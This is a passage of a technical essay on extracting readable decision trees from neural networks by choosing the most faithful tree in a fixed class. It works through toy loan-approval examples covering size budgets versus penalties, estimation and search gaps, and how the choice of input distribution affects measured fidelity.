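# Extracting rules from a neural network by choosing the most faithful member of a restricted class

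## Neural networks, decision trees and rule extraction

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network with rules that a person can read. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which training adjusts until the program gives good answers on examples. Networks often predict well, but a reader can learn almost nothing from these numbers about which inputs lead to which answers. Since the late 1980s, researchers have looked for ways to restate a network's behaviour as if-then rules or as a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests.

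### The network as a function

The networks discussed here are classifiers, which take a list of facts about a case, called features, and return one label from a fixed set, such as "approve" or "reject". A network's weights don't change after training, so it is a function that always gives the same input the same label.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis on rule extraction, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has five inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single output unit. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns 1 if the total is above zero. Craven's inputs have no particular meaning, so suppose that the network screens loan applications and that 1 stands for "approve":

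| Input (1 = yes, 0 = no) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Steady income | 6 |
| Savings | 4 |
| Owns a home | 4 |
| Applied online | 0 |
| Missed a payment last year | −4 |
| Constant | −9 |

An applicant with a steady income and savings scores 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is enough. Owning a home can only raise the score, but a missed payment would lower it to −3. So income and savings guarantee approval only when there is no missed payment, or when a home makes up for it. Going through the remaining cases in the same way gives three rules that together describe the network exactly:

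- If the applicant has a steady income, savings and a home, approve.
- If the applicant has a steady income, savings and no missed payment, approve.
- If the applicant has a steady income, a home and no missed payment, approve.

The network approves people who have a steady income and at least two of the following: savings, a home, and a clean payment record. It rejects everyone else.

This kind of arithmetic quickly becomes impractical. According to Craven, typical networks already had hundreds or thousands of weights in 1996. Most also have hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output and combine several inputs before passing a value on. A feature can then push the output up in one case and down in another, depending on the other features, so no single weight shows what the feature does. A concept that matters to a human expert may also be spread over many hidden units, each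 of which helps represent several other concepts.

### Decision trees and how to count their nodes

A decision tree is also a function from inputs to labels, but a reader can trace each step it takes to reach a label. A case starts at the top. Each internal node, or split, tests the case and sends it down one branch, and each end node, or leaf, assigns a label. In a very small tree for the loan example, the first split tests for a steady income. Applicants without one go straight to a leaf labeled "reject". The others go to a second split, which tests for savings and leads to "approve" if the applicant has some and "reject" if not.

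Every path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule, so this tree amounts to three of them:

- If there is no steady income, reject.
- If there is a steady income but no savings, reject.
- If there is a steady income and there are savings, approve.

Exactly one of these rules applies to any applicant. The same is true of the rules from any decision tree, so the reader never has to decide what to do when two rules conflict or none applies.

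The tree has five nodes: two splits and three leaves. A binary tree, where each split has two branches, always has *s* + 1 leaves and 2*s* + 1 nodes if it has *s* splits. This is because a tree with no splits is a single leaf, and each new split replaces a leaf with a split and two leaves under it, which adds one leaf and two nodes to the totals.

Craven and Shavlik instead count only splits in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a 1995 paper that much later work builds on. Their limit of 15 internal nodes allows trees with 31 nodes including leaves, and a "five-node" tree by their count would have eleven. Here a five-node budget always means two splits and three leaves.

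### Why researchers wanted rules from networks

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers describing 81 distinct methods, the first from 1988. Many more methods followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, possibly along with interest in neural networks themselves, but has grown again in recent years.

Researchers in the 1990s had practical reasons for extracting rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Craven's thesis lists more reasons. People who rely on a system for a task such as medical diagnosis want to know how it reaches its results before they trust it. A network may also have learned a relationship in the data that no one had noticed,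 which scientists can examine only if it is in readable form. Readable models also help developers choose better features, and they let experts who gave a system a rough theory of the subject see how training has changed that theory.

A related purpose is checking a system for safety. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions autonomous driving and power grids as areas where this matters, and defines a rule as a statement that whenever the input meets one condition, the output meets another. A single exception makes such a rule false. The rule "No applicant without a steady income gets approval" is true of the loan network, because without the income the score cannot rise above 4 + 4 − 9 = −1. By contrast, a small tree that summarizes the whole network will usually be wrong about some inputs, and its value depends on how many.

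Researchers in the 1990s extracted rules from networks, rather than training a readable decision tree on the original data, because the networks often predicted better. Craven and Shavlik compared networks with C4.5, a standard program for learning trees from data, on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks were more accurate on all four, by between 3 and 13.5 percentage points. If people will use the better predictor, that is the model that needs describing. This reason doesn't apply where a tree learned from the data predicts just as well.

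Few people outside the field adopted rule-extraction methods. Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction* that after nearly a decade of research, the technology had not had the impact it should have had.

### Reading the weights and querying the network

In their survey, Andrews and colleagues classified the methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use, and later reviews have mostly kept the scheme. "Decompositional" methods use the weights to find rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then join these into rules that lead from the inputs to the label. "Pedagogical" methods don't use the weights. They submit inputs, called queries, to the network, record the labels it returns, and look for rules that reproduce those labels.

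Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, developed a weight-reading method that describes each unit by a rule of the form "at least *n* of these *m* conditions hold". Each candidate rule has a pattern of weights that would implement it, and the method picks the rule whose pattern is closest to the unit's actual weights. A unit with ten inputs could compute 393,660 different rules of this form, but Alexander proved that the method needs to compare at most 30 of them if the inputs take the values −1 and +1. The method typically extracted two rules from a network that classifies breast tumours. One requires at least four of eight measurements to exceed their thresholds, the other requires at least three of six, and the tumour counts as malignant if both hold. These rules classified 95.2% of new cases correctly, against 95.8% for the network.

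The method works because it treats every unit as either on or off. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often take intermediate values, and that a larger network yields a longer list of rules even when the function it computes is no more complicated. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, accepted that hidden units seldom have a clear logical meaning and analysed the network as a whole. Thrun's procedure starts from a proposed rule and calculates the range of values each unit can take when the rule's conditions hold. If the resulting range at the output guarantees the rule's label, the rule is valid. The procedure still requires the weights, though the rules it yields refer only to inputs and labels. Reviewers call such mixed methods "eclectic".

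Some early methods ignored the weights and tested possible rules one by one, but the number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of features. A rule can require a yes/no feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so *n* features allow 3ⁿ combinations of conditions, which is 243 for the loan network and about 3.5 billion for a network with twenty inputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* proposed treating extraction as a learning problem. A learning program receives inputs with the network's labels and fits rules to those labels, even where the network is mistaken. If the program can query the network, it isn't limited to an existing dataset and can get as many labelled examples as time allows, from any region of the input space.

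Query-only methods use only the labels a classifier gives, so they work on any classifier, including ones that are not neural networks. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish two networks that give every input the same label but compute it differently. Queries are still enough to choose a tree by how often its labels match the network's.

### Why the definition of the task leaves the answer open

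Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper defines the task as producing a description that is "comprehensible, yet classifies instances in the same way as the network". In his 1996 thesis, Craven requires only that the description "closely approximates" the network's behaviour. The change is sensible because it is easy to make a description comprehensible or to match the network's classifications, but usually impossible to do both.

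If the inputs are discrete, a list of all possible inputs with their labels is a complete set of rules that matches the network exactly. Aytekin (2022) showed in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* how to build an exact tree for networks with continuous inputs as well. The construction is easiest to see with ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units have positive totals, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree therefore has one level of splits for each hidden unit, testing whether that unit's total is positive, and each leaf holds the weighted sum that applies there. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops).

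The obstacle is the size of these trees, which can have 2ᵈ leaves for a network with *d* hidden units. A first layer of 64 units already leads to at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. Many branches may be impossible to reach. Aytekin trained a toy network with four hidden units to compute the square of a number, and removing tests whose outcome was already certain shrank its tree from 16 leaves to 5. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, save more by building only the branches that the training data reach. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. Even then, the splits are hard to read because each one tests a weighted sum of many features. The splits at the top of the tree simply repeat the units of the first layer. Monke and colleagues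 concede that the result may be too complex to understand, and they use it to calculate how much each feature matters instead of showing it to a reader.

These exact trees show that the mismatch between an ordinary network and the rules extracted from it, a common complaint about rule extraction, comes from requiring the rules to be short. It disappears if the tree may grow without limit. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which presents networks designed so that a logical formula can be read directly off them, describes the mismatch as irreducible. That is generally true when the description must be short.

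At the other extreme, the easiest tree to understand is a single leaf. The loan network returns "reject" for 24 of its 32 possible inputs, so a leaf labeled "reject" matches it on three quarters of them. The five-node tree that tests for income and then savings matches it on 28. A thirteen-node tree, with six splits and seven leaves, can match it on all 32. The definition of the task doesn't specify which of these trees to prefer. Craven noted that on hard problems there may be no set of rules that is both simple and highly faithful, and that earlier methods gave users no controlled way to trade simplicity against fidelity. TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1995, at least let the user cap the number of splits.

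The proposal examined in the following sections starts from such a limit. We first fix the class, meaning the complete set of trees that count as readable, such as all trees with at most five nodes whose splits each test one feature. We then choose from that class a tree that agrees with the network as often as possible. For the loan network, the best trees in this class agree with the network on 28 of the 32 inputs. One of these trees tests for income and then savings, another tests for a home instead of savings, and another tests for a missed payment instead of savings.

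## The criterion stated exactly

The criterion has three ingredients: a network *f*, a class *G* of trees that count as readable, and an input distribution *D*, which assigns a probability to each possible input. The fidelity of a tree *g* is the probability that the tree and the network give the same label to an input *x* drawn from *D*:

fidelity(*g*) = Pr[*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)]

The task is to return a tree in *G* with the highest fidelity. Several trees may tie. Someone has to choose *G* and *D* before the search begins, and a different *D* can lead to a different tree. Once both are fixed, the problem has a definite answer, even if finding it takes too long in practice.

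Leo Breiman and Nong Shang posed almost the same problem in 1996. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi, 2023) quotes their version, which is to "find the tree that best represents f(x)" given a probability distribution on the inputs. The criterion adds a measure of how well a tree represents *f* and a limit on which trees can be chosen.

### The majority of three answers

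We now restrict the loan example to applicants with a steady income. For them, the network's decision depends only on whether they have savings, a home and a clean payment record. We assume that all eight combinations of answers are equally likely. The network computes a majority, approving an applicant if at least two of the answers are yes. The best possible fidelity depends on the number of nodes as follows.

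| Nodes | Best fidelity | A tree that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/8 | Reject everyone |
| 3 | 6/8 | Approve if there are savings |
| 5 | 6/8 | Approve if there are savings and a home |
| 7 | 7/8 | Approve if there are savings and also a home or a clean record |
| 9 | 7/8 | The seven-node tree with one useless split added |
| 11 | 8/8 | The seven-node tree, but also approve if there are no savings but both a home and a clean record |

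A split on savings sends four of the eight combinations down each branch. The network approves three of the four applicants with savings and rejects three of the four without, so labeling the leaves "approve" and "reject" gives a fidelity of 6/8. The one applicant with savings whom the network rejects has neither a home nor a clean record.

A second split cannot remove this exception, because recognising it takes two more answers. Suppose we split the applicants with savings by whether they own a home. The network approves both owners, but it approves one of the two non-owners and rejects the other. Any label we give the non-owners' leaf is wrong for one of them, so the fourth and fifth nodes do not raise fidelity. A third split, on the payment record of the non-owners, separates these two applicants and raises fidelity to 7/8. On the other branch, the eighth and ninth nodes likewise add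 nothing, and the tenth and eleventh complete the match. The three answers are interchangeable in the network, so starting with a different one changes none of these figures.

We can also check the five-node figure by brute force. If no path repeats a question, there are only 110 trees with at most five nodes. Their highest fidelity is 6/8, which 27 of them reach.

### Budgets, floors and penalties

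Several methods can select one tree from the trade-off between size and fidelity. One is to set a size budget, which limits the number of nodes, and choose the most faithful tree within it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), for example, compares extracted trees of size 31 with other kinds of rules by their fidelity to the same model.

A fidelity floor is the lowest fidelity we will accept, and we choose the smallest tree that reaches it. One variant of *LIMEtree* (2020), a method that explains the predictions of an image classifier, returns the shallowest tree that reaches a given level of performance. The strictest floor is 100%. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe an algorithm that meets this floor by converting a large collection of trees into the smallest single tree that gives every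 possible input the same label as the collection does.

A size budget always yields a tree, but the tree may be unfaithful. Setting a fidelity floor instead guarantees a minimum fidelity, but may require a tree too large to read. The required size can also jump as the floor rises. For the majority network, it goes from seven nodes at 85% to eleven at 90%. The smallest tree that meets the floor isn't always the most faithful tree of its size, so it makes sense to find the smallest sufficient size first and then choose the most faithful tree of that size.

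The remaining option is to charge for complexity. Vidal and Ferry's survey gives a generic formula for this: choose the *g* in *G* that minimises

*L*(*g*, *h*) + *λR*(*g*)

Here *h* is the model to be explained, *L* measures how badly *g* matches it, *R* measures the complexity of *g*, and the number *λ* sets how much complexity counts. If *L* is the probability of disagreement and *R* is the number of nodes, then *λ* is the price of a node. At a price of 1/32, the best trees of each size for the majority network have these totals:

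| Nodes | Disagreement | Price of the nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16/32 | 1/32 | 17/32 |
| 3 | 8/32 | 3/32 | **11/32** |
| 5 | 8/32 | 5/32 | 13/32 |
| 7 | 4/32 | 7/32 | **11/32** |
| 9 | 4/32 | 9/32 | 13/32 |
| 11 | 0/32 | 11/32 | **11/32** |

At a penalty of 1/32 per node, the trees with three, seven and eleven nodes tie. At a higher penalty, the three-node tree beats the seven-node tree, because the penalty on the four extra nodes exceeds the 1/8 of fidelity they add. At a lower penalty, the eleven-node tree beats the seven-node tree, because the penalty on its four extra nodes is less than the 1/8 they add. The seven-node tree is therefore never the sole winner under a per-node penalty, although choosing the most faithful tree with at most seven nodes does select it.

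This is a known weakness of adding up conflicting objectives. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Mota, Paquete and Vanderpooten, 2025) calls a solution "supported" if some weighting of the two objectives makes it optimal. If we plot disagreement against size, the seven-node tree lies on the straight line between the three-node and eleven-node trees, so it is supported but can only tie with them. A solution above such a line is "unsupported", and no weighting makes it optimal, even if no other solution is better on both objectives.

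Unsupported trees are easy to find. One occurs for a network that approves when exactly one of two answers is yes, with all four inputs equally likely. The best fidelity is 2/4 with one or three nodes, 3/4 with five, and 4/4 with seven. The five-node tree beats a single leaf only if the penalty per node is less than 1/16, and it beats the seven-node tree only if the penalty is more than 1/8. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the penalized criterion never selects the tree that is best under a five-node limit. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes software for problems with several objectives, warns that weighted sums can miss solutions in this way in discrete problems generally.

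People still often treat budgets and penalties as interchangeable. Bottou and Bousquet remark in a footnote to *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that a suitable *λ* can replace a limit on complexity. This is reasonable for the smooth linear models they analyse, but the two examples above show that it can fail for trees, whose size and fidelity change in steps.

A small penalty is still useful alongside a size limit, because it removes nodes that don't make the tree more faithful. The method for fitting trees to data in *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) allows both a limit and a penalty on the number of splits. With any penalty above zero, the best tree never repeats a test along a path, since a simpler tree would make the same errors. For the majority network, a limit of seven nodes with a penalty just above zero selects the seven-node tree. A limit of five with the same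 penalty selects the three-node tree, because no five-node tree is more faithful.

Di Teodoro and colleagues also combine a limit with a penalty. Their method represents a collection of trees with a single tree of fixed depth and penalises the number of features that tree uses. There may be no tree of that depth that matches the collection on every training example, so the method searches for the closest match.

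Of these options, a budget comes closest to deciding in advance which trees are readable. A penalty requires the user to say how much fidelity a node is worth, and there is no obvious way to choose that number.

### Interpretability as a constraint

Fixing a class in advance also avoids the need for a general definition of interpretability, on which researchers don't agree. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) model the act of enforcing interpretability instead of defining the term. They start with the set *H* of all models that a learning program might return. Someone judges which of these are interpretable, and the program must choose from that subset, *H*ᵢ, the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

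The judgement can be almost anything, such as a limit on the size or depth of a decision tree, or a requirement that the model be a neural network without hidden layers. It can also rely on people. For an image classifier, annotators could look at the regions of each image that most influence the output and say whether they seem sensible. The subset of classifiers they approve would be hard to define with a formula, but each classifier still either belongs to it or doesn't.

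Another of their examples concerns surrogates, simple models that stand in for complicated ones. A classifier counts as interpretable if some member of a simple class approximates it well, so whether the network is interpretable depends on the fidelity of the best-fitting member. If we require a fidelity of at least 80%, the majority network qualifies with a budget of seven nodes but not with five.

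Dziugaite and colleagues assume that each model either belongs to the restricted class or doesn't. Membership may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training sample. For extraction, this means the user should fix the class before seeing which trees do well on the sampled inputs. A user who redraws the class to exclude a winning tree they dislike can no longer rely on the usual statistical guarantees.

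The judgement applies to how a model is written as well as to the function it computes. For example, a formula that returns "yes" if at least one of three lists of conditions holds in full can always be rewritten as one long list of requirements, each met when at least one of three conditions holds. The long form gives the same answers but is usually much harder to read. Finding a good formula in the long form is computationally feasible when some formula fits the data perfectly, but finding one in the short form is infeasible under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Insisting on a readable form can therefore make the search harder even when it rules out none of the functions we want.

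Whichever models are judged interpretable, the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model in the full set. Restricting the choice to them can still improve the accuracy of the model a program picks from limited data, because a smaller set offers fewer chances to choose a model that fits the sample by luck. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that requiring interpretability may reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on which effect is larger.

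They call their model "admittedly simplified". It uses one judgement for everyone, so it can't represent disagreement between readers, and it doesn't cover the interpretability of individual predictions. The yes/no rule is also crude for trees. Under a five-node budget, it fully accepts a tree with five nodes and rejects one with seven. Reporting the best fidelity at every size, as in the majority table, reduces this problem by letting each reader choose a size. It still assumes that node count is a good guide to how well people understand a tree.

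### Describing the network or predicting the outcome

Dziugaite and colleagues analyse programs that learn from true labels. The calculation for extraction is much the same. Vidal and Ferry point out that existing programs for finding optimal trees would work if we replaced the true labels with the outputs of the model to be explained. The resulting tree, however, would be chosen to match the model's outputs rather than the true labels.

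Suppose that applicants in the majority example repay their loans exactly when they own a home. The network is then wrong about two of the eight combinations: it rejects homeowners with neither savings nor a clean record, and it approves people without a home who have both. A program that fits trees of at most seven nodes to the repayment records can return a tree that tests only for home ownership and is always right. The trees of this size that best match the network disagree with it on only one combination, so they must repeat at least one of its two mistakes. They therefore predict repayment less accurately than the home-ownership test, but they describe more accurately how the network treats applicants.

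High fidelity does limit how far a tree's accuracy can be from the network's. One model can be right where the other is wrong only on inputs where their labels differ, so their accuracies differ by at most the probability of disagreement. Here the network's accuracy is 6/8 and the disagreement is 1/8, so the tree's accuracy lies between 5/8 and 7/8. The seven-node tree in the table, which splits first on savings, is at the lower bound, predicting repayment correctly for 5/8 of applicants. Another tree of the same size and fidelity reaches the upper bound of 7/8. It splits first on home ownership, rejects everyone who doesn't own a home, and copies the network for everyone else.

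*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* reports both kinds of score for a prostate cancer dataset, using the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect. The neural network scores 0.723 against the true labels, and the tree extracted from it scores 0.842 against the network's labels. The tree's higher score measures its agreement with the network, so it doesn't mean that the tree classifies patients better than the network does.

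The size limit also serves a different purpose in each task. When a program fits a tree to real outcomes, a limit helps prevent it from fitting noise in the data, and users can choose the limit by checking accuracy on held-out cases. In a comparison on 109 real datasets, *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) found this tuning essential for optimal trees, although in most cases the choice of tuning method didn't matter. The network's labels contain no such noise, since the same input always gets the same label. With enough queries, a larger limit therefore never lowers the fidelity of the best tree. Checking on fresh inputs gives no reason to stop at five nodes, so the limit has to come from the people who will read the tree.

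Extraction starts with more information than ordinary learning does. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, compares ordinary learning with distillation, which means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves similarly. A learning program has only labelled examples, while a distillation program also has the complicated model itself. Since the model can supply labels, any method that learns from labelled examples can also distill, but some distillation methods have no counterpart in ordinary learning. In both settings, the distribution of inputs is unknown, and the program has only a sample from it.

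Boix-Adserà defines two standards of success. The stricter one requires the simple model to disagree with the original on at most a small fraction *ε* of inputs. The "agnostic" standard requires its disagreement to be at most *ε* above that of the best model in the class. Under both, the method must succeed with probability at least 1 − *δ*, since it might draw an unrepresentative sample. No tree with at most five nodes can meet the stricter standard for the majority network at *ε* = 0.1, because the smallest possible disagreement is 0.25. The agnostic standard allows a disagreement of up to 0.35. Disagreement here is always a multiple of 1/8, so the next possible value is 0.375, and only a best-fitting tree passes. This section's criterion corresponds to the agnostic standard, which a tree can meet even when every tree in the class describes the network badly.

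### Where the disagreement comes from

An extracted tree can disagree with the network because the class contains nothing better, because the sample was misleading, or because the search missed a better tree. To separate these causes, write *d*(*g*) for the probability that tree *g* disagrees with the network, and compare three trees:

- *g*\* is a best-fitting member of the class.
- *g*ₛ is the member that agrees with the network most often on the sampled inputs.
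- *g*ᵣ is the tree that the method returns.

The total disagreement is then

*d*(*g*ᵣ) = *d*(*g*\*) + [*d*(*g*ₛ) − *d*(*g*\*)] + [*d*(*g*ᵣ) − *d*(*g*ₛ)]

The terms on the right are, in order, the approximation gap, the estimation gap and the search gap. Bottou and Bousquet introduced this split for learning from data. In their setting outcomes can be partly random, so even the ideal predictor may make errors, and they split only the error beyond that minimum. In extraction that minimum is zero, because the network always agrees with itself, so the three gaps add up to the whole disagreement.

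The same tree can result from different gaps. Each of the following procedures can return the three-node tree that tests only for savings, which disagrees with the majority network on 2/8 of inputs:

| Procedure | Approximation gap | Estimation gap | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-node budget, all eight inputs, every tree compared | 2/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven-node budget, four sampled inputs, every tree compared | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
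| Seven-node budget, all eight inputs, one split added at a time | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |

With a budget of three nodes, no tree does better. In the second procedure, suppose that two of the four sampled applicants have both savings and a home, and the other two have neither. A test for savings labels all four correctly, so a method that breaks ties in favour of smaller trees returns that single test. The third procedure measures fidelity on every input, but it adds splits one at a time and stops when the next split doesn't raise fidelity. It stops at three nodes because the fourth and fifth don't raise fidelity, although adding the sixth and seventh as well would.

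More queries would help only the second procedure, and a more thorough search would help only the third. The first needs a larger class, which may make the tree less readable.

The estimation gap is at most twice the largest error in measuring the fidelity of any member of the class, as Dziugaite and colleagues show for learning from true labels. Suppose every tree's fidelity on the sample is within 2 percentage points of its true fidelity, and the most faithful tree has a true fidelity of 90%. That tree scores at least 88% on the sample. The tree that scores highest on the sample must also score at least 88%, so its true fidelity is at least 86%. If the search instead returns a tree that scores 1 point below the highest on the sample, the guaranteed minimum drops to 85%. The search gap can be negative, since a method that misses the highest-scoring tree may return one with higher true fidelity.

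Testing an extracted tree on fresh inputs measures only its total disagreement with the network. If the tree matches the network on 75% of them, the network may be too complicated for any tree in the class to match closely, or the method may have missed a much better tree. Telling these cases apart requires comparing every tree in the class or proving that none can do better.

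## Fidelity and the inputs on which it is measured

The criterion counts how often a tree and the network give the same label to inputs drawn from *D*. We could instead compare their predicted probabilities, and we could draw the inputs from other distributions. These choices affect how faithful a tree appears and can change which tree we choose.

### Labels, probabilities and exact equivalence

Most classifiers calculate a probability for each label and return the most probable one. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the share of test cases on which the tree and the network return the same label, and this is still common. *RCProb* (2026), a method for extracting rules from collections of trees, uses the same definition. This definition does not reflect how confident the network is. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, gives the example of a network that returns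 "yes" in two cases, with a probability of 0.51 in one and 0.99 in the other.

Burger instead takes the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities. This can reverse the ranking of two trees, as in the following example with two loan applicants:

| Model | Probability of "approve", applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Labels that match | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
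| Network | 0.51 | 0.99 | | |
| Tree A | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1 of 2 | 0.0002 |
| Tree B | 0.99 | 0.51 | 2 of 2 | 0.2304 |

Tree A's probabilities are almost identical to the network's, but the one for the first applicant falls just below 0.5. Tree B gets both labels right but both probabilities badly wrong.

If events happened as often as the network predicts, the squared difference between the tree's prediction and the network's would equal the tree's extra expected squared forecasting error. For example, a tree that predicts 0.6 where the network predicts 0.9 would have an expected squared error (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 higher than the network's. *ExplainReduce* (2025) instead uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports both label agreement and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when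 one model gives a very low probability to a label that the other gives a high probability.

Label agreement suits a reader who wants to know who gets a loan. Agreement on probabilities matters more if loan officers see the score, or if the bank might later raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, which would change the labels but not the probabilities.

The strictest standard is agreement on every possible input. A tree that meets it has 100% fidelity under any input distribution. But a tree with 100% fidelity under one distribution may disagree with the network on inputs that distribution never produces. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) remark in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. The fidelity score of a shorter explanation depends on the inputs used to measure it.

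### How the input distribution changes the best tree

We return to the majority network, which approves applicants who have at least two of three things: savings, a home and a clean payment record. We assume that half of the applicants have savings, half own a home, and the three answers are independent. We compare two five-node trees that test only for savings and a home. The "either" tree approves applicants with at least one of them, while the "both" tree approves only those with both.

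The two trees give different labels only to the half of applicants who have exactly one of the two. The network approves these people if their payment record is clean and rejects them otherwise. So the "either" tree is wrong about those with a missed payment, and the "both" tree is wrong about those with a clean record. If *c* is the share of applicants with a clean record, then

fidelity("either") = 1 − (1 − *c*)/2

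fidelity("both") = 1 − *c*/2

| Share with a clean record | "Either" tree | "Both" tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 95% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% | 55% |

In the top and bottom rows, the winner is also the most faithful of all trees with at most five nodes. A bank would therefore learn that the same network approves anyone with savings or a home if its applicants mostly pay on time, but that it requires both savings and a home if they mostly don't. Both descriptions are 95% faithful.

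### Test data and artificial inputs

Researchers usually measure fidelity on test data, meaning real cases that were not used to build the tree. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) reports this measure for trees extracted from ordinary networks on eight datasets. Average fidelity was lowest, at 81%, for predicting which patients return to hospital and highest, at 98%, for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Such figures apply to future cases that resemble the test data.

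Extraction methods often need more inputs than the data supply, so they generate artificial ones. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data, and requires only that the input pass the tests leading to the part of the tree under construction. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* first sorts the training data into overlapping clusters and draws the features separately within each one, which preserves some of the relationships between features. Both papers build their trees partly or wholly with artificial inputs but report fidelity on real test cases. Burger calls these two sources of inputs the fitting distribution and the evaluation distribution.

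Impossible inputs can be very common. Burger took 250 people from a US census dataset and generated 5,000 artificial neighbours for each by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of these neighbours broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Using noise that preserved the correlations between features made almost no difference (73.20%, against 72.86% for independent noise). The likely reason is that most people have zero capital gains and zero capital losses, so noise makes each negative about half the time. If the two are also only weakly correlated, at least one is negative in about three quarters of cases, whether or not the noise preserves their correlation. Reusing whole records of similar people avoids impossible inputs, but it produces only combinations that are already in the data.

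This problem is especially serious for a tree with few splits, since it may use one of them to match the network on people who cannot exist. But readers sometimes care about unusual inputs. For example, an engineer who wants to know how a network reacts to a broken sensor needs inputs that ordinary data rarely contain.

Measured fidelity depends heavily on which inputs are chosen, even when all of them are real. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains an image classifier with scorecards. An image earns points for components such as wheels or rows of windows, and the card accepts it as a school bus if the total is high enough. Across three main classes, the cards matched the network's decisions 99.0% of the time, with accepted and rejected images weighted equally. Most of the rejected images were random pictures that looked nothing like the target. Fidelity fell to 67%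 for beagles and 85% for school buses when it was measured only on images from the five classes closest to the target in the network's final layer.

### Fidelity near a single case

It is also possible to concentrate the inputs around one case. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour nearby. For a case *x*, it looks for the model *g* in a class *G* that minimises

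*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*)

This is the same penalized criterion, with *L* for the mismatch and *Ω* for complexity, except that *π*ₓ now gives more weight to inputs closer to *x*. To explain how a network classifies a text, LIME deletes random words, records the network's output for each altered text, and fits a weighted sum of a few words to those outputs. Its complexity term is infinite for any explanation with more than *K* words and zero otherwise, so the penalty acts as a size budget.

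Weighting inputs by their closeness to *x* has the same effect as drawing the closer ones more often. LIME is therefore a local version of the criterion. It uses a different input distribution for each case and usually fits linear models instead of trees.

Two local explanations can contradict each other even when each has perfect fidelity on the inputs it covers. Suppose we explain the majority network's decision about an applicant with a clean record and consider only neighbours who also have one. The "either" tree then has a fidelity of 100%. If the applicant and all the neighbours have a missed payment instead, the "both" tree has a fidelity of 100%. Neither tree shows that how the network treats savings and homes depends on the payment record.

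Ribeiro and colleagues note that local fidelity doesn't imply global fidelity, but that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. The second claim is true if agreement is exact, but not if it is averaged over inputs. Overall disagreement is the average of each region's disagreement, weighted by the probability that an input falls in that region, so a tree with 95% fidelity could disagree with the network on every input in a region that contains 5% of them.

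Burger found a milder version of this with a network trained on two features to separate two interlocking crescents of points. For each of 50 points near the network's decision boundary, Burger fitted a simple model to 3,000 random neighbours and tested it on 4,500 others. The simple models were less faithful close to the points they were meant to explain. Their average squared difference from the network was 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 of the point, compared with 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood. With the noise Burger used to generate neighbours, only about 4% fall that close, so they hardly affect the overall score.

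### The single-leaf baseline

If a network says "no" to 95% of inputs, a single leaf labeled "no" has a fidelity of 95%. It reveals nothing about which inputs get a "yes", and it can even beat a tree that does. Suppose that the network says "yes" to 50 of 1,000 inputs. A second tree says "yes" to 40 of those 50 but also to 60 of the other 950. It agrees with the network on 40 + 890 = 930 inputs, which is fewer than the leaf's 950. Several other measures rank the two trees the other way round:

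| Measure | Single leaf | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 93% |
| Average of per-class agreement | 50% | 87% |
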